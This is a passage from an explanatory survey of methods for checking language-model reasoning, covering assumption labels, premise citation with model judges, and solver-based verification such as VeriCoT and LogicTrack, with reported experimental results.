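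de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, attached assumption sets to the statements instead. Each statement has a label, which is a list of the assumption sets from which the program has found a way to derive it. Take these assumptions about the parcel:

- A: if the shop has sent the parcel, the tracking page shows it.
- B: the tracking page doesn't show it.
- C: the parcel is still on the shop's shelf.
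- D: customers can cancel any order that the shop hasn't sent.

A and B together imply "the shop hasn't sent the parcel", and so does C alone. The label of that statement is therefore {A, B}, {C}. If A turns out to be false, the statement still follows from C. If C is false as well, the label is empty, leaving no grounds for the statement.

To label a new conclusion, the system picks one set from the label of each statement used, merges them, and repeats this for every combination. "The customer can cancel" follows from "the shop hasn't sent the parcel" and D, so its label is {A, B, D}, {C, D}. The system leaves out redundant sets. If somebody derives "the shop hasn't sent the parcel" a third time, from A and C, the system doesn't add {A, C} to that statement's label, because C alone is enough.

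de Kleer requires four things of every label:

- It is consistent: none of its sets leads to a contradiction.
- It is sound: the statement follows from each set by the recorded inferences.
- It is complete: any consistent set of assumptions that yields the statement contains one of the listed sets.
- It is minimal: no listed set contains another.

The label is complete only with respect to the inferences the program has recorded. If the program hasn't recorded that C implies the parcel hasn't gone, C won't appear in the label.

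When some assumptions lead to a contradiction, the system stores them as a "nogood" and removes every set that contains them from every label. In the argument about the thousand pounds, lines 1, 2 and 3 form a nogood. The only set in r's label was {1, 2, 3}, so that label is now empty. The line q keeps its label {1, 3} because those two assumptions are consistent. De Kleer argues that a contradiction should affect only the statements that depend on it, even though in classical logic it entails everything. His basic system has no discharge rule, whereas a tabular proof can go on to conclude "not p" from lines 1 and 2.

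Solvers now provide something similar. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a program that adds a model's answers one at a time to a list of commitments and uses a solver to check whether they can all be true. When they can't, the solver returns an "unsat core", a subset of the answers that by itself conflicts with the premises.

De Kleer's labels are redundant in the same way as the assumption column, since they "can be computed from the justifications". He stores them because recomputing them each time would be too slow. The program can then check whether a statement holds under given assumptions simply by comparing sets, and he considered the system practical with a thousand assumptions. Adding an inference is easy, but deleting one can require the program to revise every label. He therefore attaches an extra assumption to any inference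 he might later need to cancel, and cancels it by marking that assumption as contradictory. A tabular proof can treat a doubtful general rule in much the same way, by entering it as an assumption on its own line.

A program could build labels like these from several tabular proofs that start from the same premises. It would collect the lines that share a formula, list their assumption sets, and drop any set that contains another. In the candidate example, one proof would derive "choose B" from B's priority and another would derive it from the scores. If the priority is withdrawn, the set from the scores remains, so the program can report that "choose B" still follows without running the model again.

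## Does citing premises help when the steps stay in ordinary language?

A program can check a tabular proof because the proof's lines contain formulas. Most reasoning traces are written in ordinary language, and no simple program can tell whether one sentence follows from others. Several research groups have therefore kept the line numbers and citations, left the steps as sentences, and asked a language model to judge whether each step follows from the lines it cites.

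### Natural Program

Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced an early version of this idea, called Natural Program. The prompt tells a model to write down every statement in the question with a number, then to answer step by step, marking each step with the smallest set of earlier lines that it uses. The prompt also contains a worked example, which goes roughly like this:

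| Line | Statement | Cited lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice gets 5 apples. | |
| 2 | Apples cost $2 each, but Alice gets 50% off. | |
| 3 | She sells 2 of the apples for $1. | |
| 4 | How much money is Alice out? | |
| 5 | Each apple costs her $1. | 2 |
| 6 | The 5 apples cost her $5. | 1, 5 |
| 7 | She gets $1 back. | 3 |
| 8 | She is out $5 − $1 = $4. | 6, 7 |
| 9 | The answer to the question is $4. | 4, 8 |

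In the original layout, line 6 begins "#6. (by #1 #5)". The format has no rule names or assumption column. It also has no way to discharge an assumption, so if the citations are right, following them back from line 9 finds everything the answer depends on.

A second prompt is for judging a single step with a model. It contains the cited lines and the step, so for line 6 it would include lines 1 and 5 but nothing about the resale. Another worked example demonstrates three checks: whether every number in the step comes from the cited lines, whether the reasoning makes sense, and whether the arithmetic is right. By default, Ling and colleagues collected three verdicts on each step and took the majority. A solution passed only if all its steps passed.

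The judge is strict about citations. In one example, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. GPT-3.5-turbo numbered these two facts 1 and 2, calculated 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46, and cited only line 2. The answer is correct, but the judge rejected the step because it doesn't follow from line 2 alone, which gives only the difference between the months.

Someone who only wants to know how much it rained in April loses a good solution this way. But if the March figure turns out to be wrong, a program that follows the citations won't find that the April figure depends on it.

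### How much of the improvement comes from the citations?

The main experiment used six sets of problems. Four were mathematical, one asked for dates, and one asked for the last letters of words. From each set, the researchers took 50 solutions that human annotators had marked valid and 50 they had marked as containing mistakes. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the solutions. The table shows averages over the six sets.

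| What the judge saw | Valid solutions accepted | Flawed solutions detected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole solution at once | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step at a time, with all earlier lines | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step at a time, with cited lines only | 85% | 54% | 69% |
| The same, without the worked example of judging | 75% | 31% | 53% |

When the judge saw whole solutions, it accepted nearly all of them, so its 52% accuracy is close to chance. When it saw single steps with cited lines, its average accuracy rose to 69%. But this comparison changes several things at once, since the solutions in the first row were also ordinary traces rather than Natural Programs, and the judge's worked examples were different.

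The second and third rows test the citations more cleanly because they differ only in which lines the judge sees. Hiding the uncited lines raised the average from 57% to 69%. Most of the improvement in detecting flaws already appears in the second row, so it probably came from judging one step at a time with detailed instructions. The citations did more to stop the judge from rejecting valid solutions, but much of that gain came from the date problems, where acceptance rose from 26% to 90%. Without those problems, the citations raised acceptance from 73% to 83% and detection from 42% to 54%.

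The last row suggests that the citations are of little use to a judge that doesn't know what to look for.

Results also varied by task. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the judge correctly classified 84% of the valid solutions and 84% of the flawed ones. On the last-letters task, it detected only 6% of the flawed ones. Ling and colleagues suspect this is because each step in that task depends on all the steps before it, so few earlier steps can be hidden from the judge.

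Taking ten verdicts per step from the judge instead of one raised detection only from 38% to 40% on a set of simple addition and subtraction problems. The judge seems to miss the same flaws each time.

Some of the judge's mistakes were in the simplest check, which is whether a number appears in the cited text. One step said that one person would take 240 hours to paint a house, a figure that appeared nowhere in the cited text. The judge acknowledged that the figure was missing but passed the step on the confused grounds that it came from another number. In a different problem, the judge rejected a valid step because it missed the number 120 in the cited text. A program that searched the cited text for each number would have judged both steps correctly.

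### Stricter checking and slightly worse answers

Ling and colleagues had the model write ten solutions to each question, discarded those with a rejected step, and took the most common answer among the rest. This takes 150 verdicts for a problem with five steps. Accuracy fell slightly, for example from 92.98% to 92.60% on the last-letters task.

Their explanation is that the judge discarded many solutions that had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which removed votes for the right answer. In the 8.4% of GSM8K problems where the vote was close enough for the filter to matter, the judge discarded 46.2% of the solutions with right answers and 40.6% of those with wrong ones. Of the discarded solutions with right answers, 76.3% contained faulty reasoning.

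This seems right as far as it goes, but the same figures imply that the judge caught only 41% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers, compared with about 75% of those with right answers. Perhaps the judge is best at catching the least harmful faults, since a flawed solution with a right answer may often have a fault like the rainfall citation, which is easier to spot than a misunderstanding of the problem.

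### Adding the citations afterwards

Natural Program requires the model to write in the format from the start. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a model to add premise citations to ordinary step-by-step solutions. By its definition, a step's premises must together be enough to check the step, and each must be necessary for the check.

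GPT-4o identified 94% of the premises in GSM8K solutions and 90% in solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. About 14% of the premises it listed on GSM8K and 31% on MATH were unnecessary. Extra premises matter less than missing ones, because a judge can still check a step that has one too many. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool for diagnosing reasoning errors that uses GPT-5 to identify each step's premises in much the same way.

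The citations also help find errors that a step inherits. Suppose step 4 gets a price wrong and step 5 multiplies that price by the correct quantity. Step 5's result is wrong even though the step adds no new mistake, which Mukherjee and colleagues call an accumulation error. In their method, a model checks each step's calculation by itself, then checks whether the step is consistent with its premises. A program then follows the citations and marks every step that passed both checks but relies on a faulty one. This works for arithmetic, but an argument with temporary assumptions would also need the assumption column.

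The test used 607 solutions by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Of these, 203 had right answers, 214 had wrong answers, and 190 contained errors inserted by GPT-4o. Another model, o1-preview, labeled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and found problems with the premises in 4 and with the error labels in 5.

Seven models judged the steps of solutions from four sets of problems, and average accuracy rose in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and problem set. For GPT-4o on GSM8K, it rose from 68.5% to 79.8%. It fell only for the smallest Llama model on MATH, from 60.2% to 54.9%. The next table gives the results for GSM8K solutions with wrong answers.

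| Judge and what it saw | Correct steps | Steps with their own error | Steps with an inherited error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

The gains are by far the largest in the last column, where a program helps recognise inherited errors. When the model was given all earlier steps, it had to recognise those errors by itself. So the overall averages probably overstate how much better a model judges a step when it is given less text.

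The method also made the judges, especially the smaller models, reject more correct steps. On MATH solutions with right answers, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 51.0%, and GPT-4o's from 98.6% to 91.8%.

Inserted errors were easier to find than natural ones. With premises only, GPT-4o averaged 86.7% on the GSM8K solutions with inserted errors and 65.2% on those that were wrong to begin with. Tests that rely on inserted errors are therefore likely to overstate how well a judge finds natural errors.

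### How much should the judge see?

The experiments so far suggest that a judge should see as little as possible, but Fang, Zhang and colleagues found in *Graph of Verification* (AAAI 2026) that this depends on the material.

Their first test used number triangles. The solver starts with a row of four-digit numbers, adds each neighbouring pair to get a shorter row, and repeats this until one number is left. Eight starting numbers require 28 additions. The researchers changed one digit in about half of the solutions. The judge saw either the whole solution or one addition at a time, with the two numbers being added.

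The judges' F1 scores combine the share of correct solutions they accepted with the share of flawed ones in which they found the first error. With eight starting numbers, Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.5 on whole solutions and 98.1 on single additions. With two starting numbers, which require only one addition, it scored 99.6 and 98.7. So splitting up a solution helps more as the solution gets longer. But the errors were planted, and the steps were simple arithmetic that a calculator could check.

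For ordinary mathematical prose, the researchers used ProcessBench, a set of model-written solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. Here they showed the judge one paragraph at a time, along with all the paragraphs it had already accepted. These are the F1 scores, with those for Mukherjee and colleagues' method in the middle column:

| Judge and problems | Whole solution | Extracted premises only | All earlier paragraphs |
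|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 47.3 | 47.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 34.6 | 43.3 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GSM8K | 59.8 | 70.0 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MATH | 49.4 | 66.5 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GSM8K | 75.6 | 74.1 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH | 60.7 | 66.5 | 75.2 |

Showing all the earlier steps gave the best score each time. On the harder OlympiadBench problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 65.2 when shown all the earlier steps, compared with 35.9 when judging the whole solution. There are no figures for extracted premises on those problems.

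Fang and colleagues blame premise extraction, which they consider fragile in loosely written text. This may be part of the reason, but in the earlier experiments, GPT-4o did about as well with premises it had picked out itself (79.8% on GSM8K) as with those from o1-preview (78.7%). The comparison is also rough. The middle column comes from Mukherjee and colleagues' reply to their reviewers, because their code wasn't available, so the two methods may differ in more than the context they gave the judge.

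Another possible reason is that the tests count different things as errors. A Natural Program step with a missing citation is faulty, and the judge should reject it. ProcessBench solutions have no citations, and their labels concern only the mathematics. If a method extracts too few premises and then rejects a correct step, it loses points, even though the step doesn't follow from those premises.

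A checker could judge a step on its cited lines first and, if the step fails, judge it again using all the earlier lines. A step that passes the second time probably has a bad citation, while one that fails again probably has a bad inference. Ansari and Liza's comparison of cited premises with the full list separates these errors in the same way, but with a solver as the judge.

### Judging logical steps

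Most of these problems are arithmetic, where a wrong number often reveals the error. In *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains*, Sadeddine and Suchanek (2025) collected 1,409 chains of logical reasoning. The chains contain 5,194 steps, each written as a list of premises and a conclusion. For every step, they recorded whether the conclusion follows from the premises (validity) and whether each premise comes from the question or an earlier conclusion (groundedness). Their annotations agreed 98.6% of the time.

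A step can pass one of the two tests, validity and grounding, and fail the other. In the paper's example, a model is told that every game on a list either won critical acclaim or sold a million copies, and that *Legend of Zelda* is on the list but didn't win acclaim. It must decide whether the game sold a million copies. The model first concludes that the game won acclaim, which doesn't follow. It then adds its own premise that acclaimed games sell a million copies, and concludes that this one did. The second step is valid but ungrounded, and the final answer is correct.

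The researchers made some chains by introducing errors into correct proofs from existing datasets, and language models wrote the others. On FOLIO, a set of varied logic problems in natural English, Llama 3 gave the right answer 72% of the time, and 67% of its steps were valid.

The researchers then gave a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters only the premises and conclusion of each step, and asked whether the premises entailed the conclusion. The model accepted too many invalid steps. On the FOLIO chains generated by Llama 2, it accepted 95% of the valid steps, but only 60% of the steps it accepted were valid. About half of all the steps in those chains were valid, so it must have accepted roughly two-thirds of the invalid ones.

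How often the judge accepted an invalid step also depended on the type of error. In one set of simple artificial problems, the researchers either inserted a "not" into a step or deleted one of its premises. They report that the judge accepted about one in twenty of the invalid steps with an inserted "not" and about one in four of those with a deleted premise. This suggests that missing citations would be hard to catch, since a step with a missing citation looks just like a step with a deleted premise.

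Even when the uncited lines are hidden, a judge may fill such gaps from what it learned in training. One step in the dataset goes from the premises that all professional tennis players are athletes and that Djokovic is an athlete to the conclusion that Djokovic is a professional tennis player. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. A hybrid program by Sadeddine and Suchanek, which uses a language model to compare simple sentences, accepted the step because the model classified "Djokovic is an athlete" as entailing the conclusion. They suspect that the model relied on information about Djokovic from its training.

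Methods that translate whole steps into logic were stricter. On the same Llama 2 chains, 85% of the steps one such method accepted were valid, but it accepted only 48% of the valid steps.

### Do stronger models still benefit?

The judges above are old or small by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger model might find the relevant lines without help. The best evidence that a stronger model still benefits from cited premises comes from *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). In that paper, a model rewrites a mathematical proof as a series of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and a short proof in ordinary mathematical prose. A module can inherit premises from the part of the proof that contains it, as when a section begins "let S be a vector space". These inherited premises are the closest thing in these experiments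 to an assumption column.

The judge receives one module at a time, along with that module's own and inherited premises and the statements of any other modules it uses. When the proof uses another module's conclusion, the judge must check that the proof first establishes that module's premises. A final prompt is used to decide which reported errors are serious.

In one olympiad solution, an early result shows that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later proof wrongly concludes from this that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign, but S could contain 1 and −2. The judge caught the mistake because the module put the earlier result beside the proof that misused it.

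On 200 model-written proofs of competition problems, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the errors with or without the modules, after eight attempts at each proof. With the modules, it wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. On 35 research papers with known errors, the modules helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4.

The strongest judge, GPT-5.5, checked 16 proofs in which expert referees had found 24 errors. In a single run, it found 66% of the errors with modules and 54% when judging the whole proof, with about the same share of false alarms. The difference is about three errors, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

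Barkallah and colleagues also tried judging each original step with the whole solution in view, and judging each step with no context, but both did worse than the full method. Judging the rewritten proof all at once still worked better than judging the original, so part of the benefit seems to come from writing the premises out. The gain persists with stronger models, at least in mathematics, but it comes from several changes, and citation is only one of them.

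### What a program can check without understanding the sentences

A program can check the citations for circular support and unused lines, as it does in a tabular proof. It can also pass the exact text of the cited lines to the judge and mark every step that relies on a rejected step.

Citing premises by number has an advantage over copying them out, because the model has no text to reword. Sadeddine and Suchanek tried a simple program that accepts a premise only if it appears word for word in the question or an earlier conclusion. On the FOLIO chains by Llama 2 and Llama 3, it accepted almost no steps with invented premises, but it rejected 23% and 12% of the steps whose premises were all genuine, presumably because the model had reworded some of them. In Natural Program, however, the model also writes the numbered statements of the question, so someone still has to compare those with the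 original.

A model still has to judge whether each step follows and whether its citations are sufficient. The guarantee for tabular proofs depended on every accepted line being valid, so it doesn't hold if the model sometimes accepts an invalid step. The model may also reject valid steps. If it accepts 95% of them and its mistakes are independent, a flawless solution with twenty steps has only a 36% chance of passing.

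## Can a solver check the steps once they are translated into logic?

A solver such as Z3 doesn't make the mistakes a language model makes when judging whether a step follows. But it works only on formulas, so in all the systems below, another language model first translates the sentences and supplies the premises the writer left out.

### One argument through the pipeline

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example. According to a document, a child qualifies for benefits if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. Asked whether Charlie qualifies in 2023, a model answers yes in four steps. The table shows a slightly simplified formula for each step and the hidden premise that a second call to a model supplies. In the formulas, ∀x means "for every x".

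| Step | Formula | Premise supplied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | born(charlie) = 2005 ∧ withParent(charlie) | The same statement | Question |
| 2. Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | A person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. | Common sense |
| 3. A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. | ∀x (age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ withParent(x) → qualifies(x)) | A child who is under 21 and lives with a parent qualifies. | Document |
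| 4. Therefore, Charlie qualifies in 2023. | qualifies(charlie) | None | |

To test step 2, the program gives the solver everything it has accepted so far, plus the step's negation, that Charlie is over 18 in 2023. The solver then checks whether all of these statements can be true together. At first they can, because the solver can do arithmetic but treats "age" and "born" as names without meaning. It can find a case in which Charlie was born in 2005 and is 40 in 2023, so step 2 doesn't follow yet.

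The model then adds the premise about ages, which limits Charlie's age to 2023 − 2005 = 18. Now the negated step contradicts the premises, so the premises entail the step.

The program also runs the test with the step itself instead of its negation. There are four possible results:

- The premises contradict the negated step, so the step follows.
- The premises contradict the step, so the step is wrong if the premises are true.
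- The premises contradict neither, so they leave the question open and a premise may be missing.
- The solver runs out of time or can't decide.

The second and third results are easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues remark that if step 2 had given Charlie's age as "at most 15", the premise about ages would contradict it. But that premise sets only an upper limit, and Charlie could be 14 without violating it, so the solver would find the step unsupported, not contradicted. To get a contradiction, the program would also need a lower limit, such as that a person's age is at least the current year minus their birth year minus one.

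### What VeriCoT does with each step

VeriCoT translates the steps in order. The model first tries to write a formula with the symbols it has already used. If it can't, it declares new ones and tries again, up to three times. Reusing symbols matters because the solver wouldn't treat "charlie" in one step and "child1" in another as the same person.

If the translation succeeds, the program checks whether the accepted statements contradict or entail the new formula. If they do neither, it prompts the model for supporting premises from the question, the document or common sense. The model writes several candidates in English and translates each one. The program drops any that conflict with what it has already accepted, combines the rest, and tests the step again. A step can therefore fail because it is untranslatable, contradicted, or "ungrounded", meaning that the model produced no premises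 sufficient to support it. Ungrounded steps were the most common failure.

A trace passes only if every step passes. The user then gets a list of the premises behind the whole trace, similar to the assumption set on the last line of a tabular proof. But VeriCoT's steps don't cite earlier lines, because each step may draw on everything accepted before it. A reader who doubts one premise can't tell from the list which steps need it.

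One failed trace contained the claim that connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, followed by the conclusion that large therapeutic molecules can pass through them. The model had added the premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, so the solver found a contradiction. The solver seems to have caught a real error, but the result depends on the added premise. If that premise were false, the solver would have rejected a correct step.

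In a trace about tax law, the program couldn't translate the remark that there "might be jurisdictional implications", because its logic can't express possibility. The answer didn't depend on the remark, and the model deleted it when asked to revise.

### Who checks the hidden premises?

Generating premises is risky because the program prompts the model for any premise that would make the step follow. Suppose a step in a trace concludes that Dana doesn't qualify because she lives alone. The document doesn't support this, since it doesn't make the rule about children the only way to qualify. But the model could add the premise that nobody who lives alone qualifies, and the solver would accept the step because the new premise doesn't contradict anything.

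VeriCoT therefore has an optional stage in which a model evaluates the premises. If a premise is meant to come from the document, the model is given the document and checks whether the premise can be attributed to it. If a premise is meant to be common sense, the model checks whether it is acceptable in context.

On the three datasets tested, the judge approved 87% to 96% of the premises from the text and 84% to 93% of the common-sense ones. It rated only 77% to 81% of the common-sense premises as necessary. The judge is a language model, so its ratings may be too generous. Even if they are accurate, the chance of an error in a trace grows with each added premise.

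### Does passing predict a right answer?

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 400 questions from ProofWriter (puzzles with invented facts and rules), 340 biomedical questions from BioASQ, and 367 tax-law questions from SARA. The last column below is calculated from their other figures.

| Dataset | Traces that passed | Right answers overall | Right answers among passing traces | Right answers among failing traces |
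|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

On ProofWriter, passing is strong evidence that the answer is right, but on BioASQ it is hardly any evidence. About 86 BioASQ traces passed, and they contained only three or four more right answers than the same number of failing traces would have. Passing is only slightly stronger evidence on SARA. Failing is also little evidence that an answer is wrong on BioASQ and SARA, since about four in five failing traces had the right answer.

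Without premise generation, VeriCoT's pass rates fell to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. So most of the traces VeriCoT accepts depend on premises that a model supplied after seeing the step they support.

Feng and colleagues also sent each failed trace back to the model with the errors and asked for a revision. Pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%, but overall accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on each dataset and fell on ProofWriter. The revisions seem to have made the traces easier to check without making the answers much better.

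### LogicTrack: checking while the model writes

VeriCoT waits for a complete trace. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, check each step before the model writes the next one. The model has to declare three things in every step:

- the context, which is the given statements and earlier conclusions that the step uses;
- the explanation, which is any background knowledge it relies on, such as "a father is a parent";
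- the conclusion.

The model that does the reasoning has to state its own hidden premises. The prompt allows it to add links between words, such as synonyms and definitions, but not to use them to fill logical gaps. GPT-4o-mini translates the context, explanation and conclusion into logic, and Z3 tests whether the first two entail the third.

This is closer to a tabular proof than VeriCoT is, because the program tests each step using only the context declared for it. But the model can list more statements than a step needs. In one sample trace, from a model trained on LogicTrack's output, the first step lists all eighteen given statements as its context.

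Each step gets a score with two parts. The first part is 1 if the premises are grounded in the question's given statements, the background knowledge is acceptable, and all of it can be true together, and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o-mini judges the grounding and is told to be lenient, flagging only direct conflicts with the given statements. The second part is 1 if the solver proves the step, 0 if it refutes the step or the translation keeps failing, and partial credit if the solver can't decide. The definition doesn't cover conclusions that are unsupported but not refuted, so those presumably get partial credit too.

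If a step's combined score is below 0.8, or the average for the trace falls below 0.5, the program sends the model an error report with an instruction to rewrite the trace from that step onward. The model gets two attempts. If both fail, the program keeps the attempt with the higher score and moves on. A finished LogicTrack trace can therefore contain failed steps, and later steps may build on them.

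Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight datasets, including FOLIO, ProofWriter and SARA. Here are the averages for four of the models, without and with LogicTrack:

| Model | Right answers | Steps that failed the check | Right answer and every step verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0% → 81.1% | 62.7% → 54.8% | 19.4% → 27.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% → 78.5% | 37.3% → 19.0% | 21.5% → 46.6% |
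| GPT-5-nano | 68.5% → 70.4% | 38.3% → 25.7% | 26.1% → 39.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% → 56.8% | 41.7% → 18.7% | 9.2% → 32.8% |

The steps improved much more than the answers, partly because the program keeps rewriting steps until they pass a check and then scores them with the same check.

The paper doesn't report how often a fully verified trace had the right answer, so we can't directly measure how well passing verification predicts correctness. The comparison between models isn't encouraging, because Gemini gave the most right answers of the seven but also had the most failed steps. How easily a model's steps translate into logic may depend on its writing style as much as on its reasoning.

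Answers also improved without the solver score. On SARA, retrying steps based on the premise score alone raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 10.7 points, compared with 12.9 for the solver score alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 11.0 points with the premise score and 9.6 with the solver score. Some of the gain in all these cases may come from giving the model another try.

### FoVer and VeryTrace

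The results so far compare the checker's verdicts with final answers, which is a poor test of whether it catches bad reasoning. *FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) used a better test, the REVEAL collection of real model-written reasoning, in which people have labeled the logic separately from the facts.

FoVer translates a whole piece of reasoning at once into a short Python program for Z3. It separates the premises into claims from the text, definitions, and common knowledge that the model adds. If the claims contradict each other, or the common knowledge contradicts the other premises, the program stops with an error. It also rejects a conclusion that appears among the definitions or the common knowledge. Pei and colleagues found no such case, but the test only checks for the conclusion itself, so an added premise that implies the conclusion in one step would pass.

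They compared FoVer with simply asking the same model for a verdict, on 120 answers from each of two sources:

| Model and source | Model's own verdict | FoVer without common knowledge | FoVer with common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, StrategyQA | 79.2% | 50.8% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, MuSiQue | 55.0% | 70.0% | 74.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, StrategyQA | 75.8% | 53.3% | 68.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MuSiQue | 64.2% | 71.7% | 78.3% |

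FoVer did better on MuSiQue, where the questions ask for specific facts, than on StrategyQA, where they are vaguer. Many of its errors on StrategyQA came from programs that wouldn't run. When the program did run with common knowledge, it was right about 83% of the time with either model.

Common knowledge helped in all four rows, but on ProofWriter it reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 95.5% to 89.5%. This is because ProofWriter's invented facts are often false in the real world, so a true premise about mice, for example, can contradict a puzzle's facts about them.

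*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) uses programs and model judges instead of a solver. A model rewrites the reasoning trace as numbered steps of four types (ASSUME, COMPUTE, DEDUCE and CONCLUDE), citing earlier facts or steps as premises. A program runs the calculations and checks that no step cites a later one, and a model judges the deductions.

An ASSUME step takes a statement from the problem's context, and VeryTrace defines assumptions as facts that hold throughout the reasoning. There is no rule for discharging them, so in a tabular proof an ASSUME step would be a given premise rather than a temporary assumption. The running example's "suppose the shop has sent the parcel" doesn't fit naturally into VeryTrace's format, because the supposition would stay in force after the contradiction.

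VeryTrace takes a useful precaution against convenient premises by having a model list the problem's facts, assumptions and constraints in one call, without seeing the trace. The model therefore can't leave out a constraint just because the trace broke it. But the next stage prompts the model to add any further assumptions that the trace relies on, which lets some of the convenient premises back in.

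With Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, VeryTrace and its repair loop raised accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 83% to 90%, a gain of two problems out of thirty. On robot-planning tasks, success rose from 60% to 89%. Tested by itself on the grade-school problems in ProcessBench, the checker accepted 9.7% of flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of correct ones. The program verified 81% of the COMPUTE steps on AIME, but only 3% on a set of questions about family relationships.

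### How a wrong formula lets a bad step pass

Let's return to Dana, who is said not to qualify because she doesn't live with a parent. Whether the solver accepts this depends on how the model translates "a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with a parent":

| Formula for the rule | Can Dana qualify without living with a parent? | Verdict on the step |
|---|---|---|
| ∀x (under21(x) ∧ withParent(x) → qualifies(x)) | Yes, perhaps under another rule | Doesn't follow |
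| ∀x (qualifies(x) → under21(x) ∧ withParent(x)) | No | Follows |

The second formula turns "if" into "only if". The solver checks the formulas correctly in both rows, but because of this mistranslation it accepts a fallacy in the second.

The solver would find a conflict elsewhere if the model made the mistake only once. Suppose the trace restates the rule before applying it to Dana. If the model translates the document's rule correctly but reverses the restatement, the solver finds that the restatement doesn't follow. If the model reverses both, the two formulas match, so the restatement passes, and so does the conclusion about Dana. The same model usually translates both, so it is likely to make the same mistake twice.

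Like a proof checker, the solver isn't given the English sentences, so it can't detect this. Replacing "qualifies" with "is bald" throughout wouldn't change any verdict.

A mistranslation can also make a step so weak that it can't fail. This happened in one of Feng and colleagues' own examples, a ProofWriter puzzle about whether a mouse visits a rabbit. Step 2 concludes that the tiger visits the mouse. Step 3 is supposed to conclude that the mouse is big, since anything that visits the mouse makes it big. But its formula has this form:

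(p ∧ (p → q)) → q

Here p stands for "the tiger visits the mouse" and q for "the mouse is big", and I have simplified the rule to cover only the tiger. The formula is true whatever p and q stand for. It means only that the mouse is big if the tiger visits and the rule holds. VeriCoT rejected step 2 but passed steps 3, 4 and 5, whose formulas are all of this kind.

In a tabular proof, these lines would have no assumptions listed on their left, which is odd for a claim about a particular mouse. A program could catch them by using the solver to check whether a step's formula follows from no premises.

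The whole trace still failed because of step 2, and the model revised it. The revised trace passed. Its steps 2 to 4 are again conditionals, and this time they follow from the puzzle's rules. However, they would follow even if the mouse had never eaten the tiger, which is the fact the argument starts from.

### How accurate are the translations?

Published estimates of how accurately language models translate text into logic vary widely. The FOLIO paper reports about 52% for GPT-4 without worked examples and 62% with a few. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, found 72% to 94% for four other models. They argue that the difference comes largely from how the tests are scored.

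In the FOLIO test, the model translates a whole story and its conclusion into formulas, using symbols of its own choice. It succeeds if the formulas give the right label (true, false or unknown). One bad formula can therefore lower the score as much as a story full of them. Brunello and colleagues instead gave the model one sentence at a time, along with a list of symbols and their meanings, and used Z3 to test whether its formula was equivalent to a reference formula.

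| Model | 159 logic-course exercises | 1,565 FOLIO premises |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B | 85% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 72% |

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. FOLIO stories have about five premises each, plus a conclusion. A model that translates each sentence correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all six right only 26% of the time. It can still reach the right label if the conclusion doesn't depend on the wrong formula, which is presumably why the FOLIO figures aren't that low. For checking a reasoning trace, the stricter measure, which requires every formula to be right, is more relevant because the verdict depends on many formulas at once.

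Some of the reference formulas are also wrong. Brunello and colleagues examined 302 FOLIO premises that both GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini had failed every time, and found errors in 93 of the references. If o3-mini's formulas were right in all 93 cases, its score would rise from 80% to about 86%. But the models had an easier task than in VeriCoT, because they didn't have to choose the symbols.

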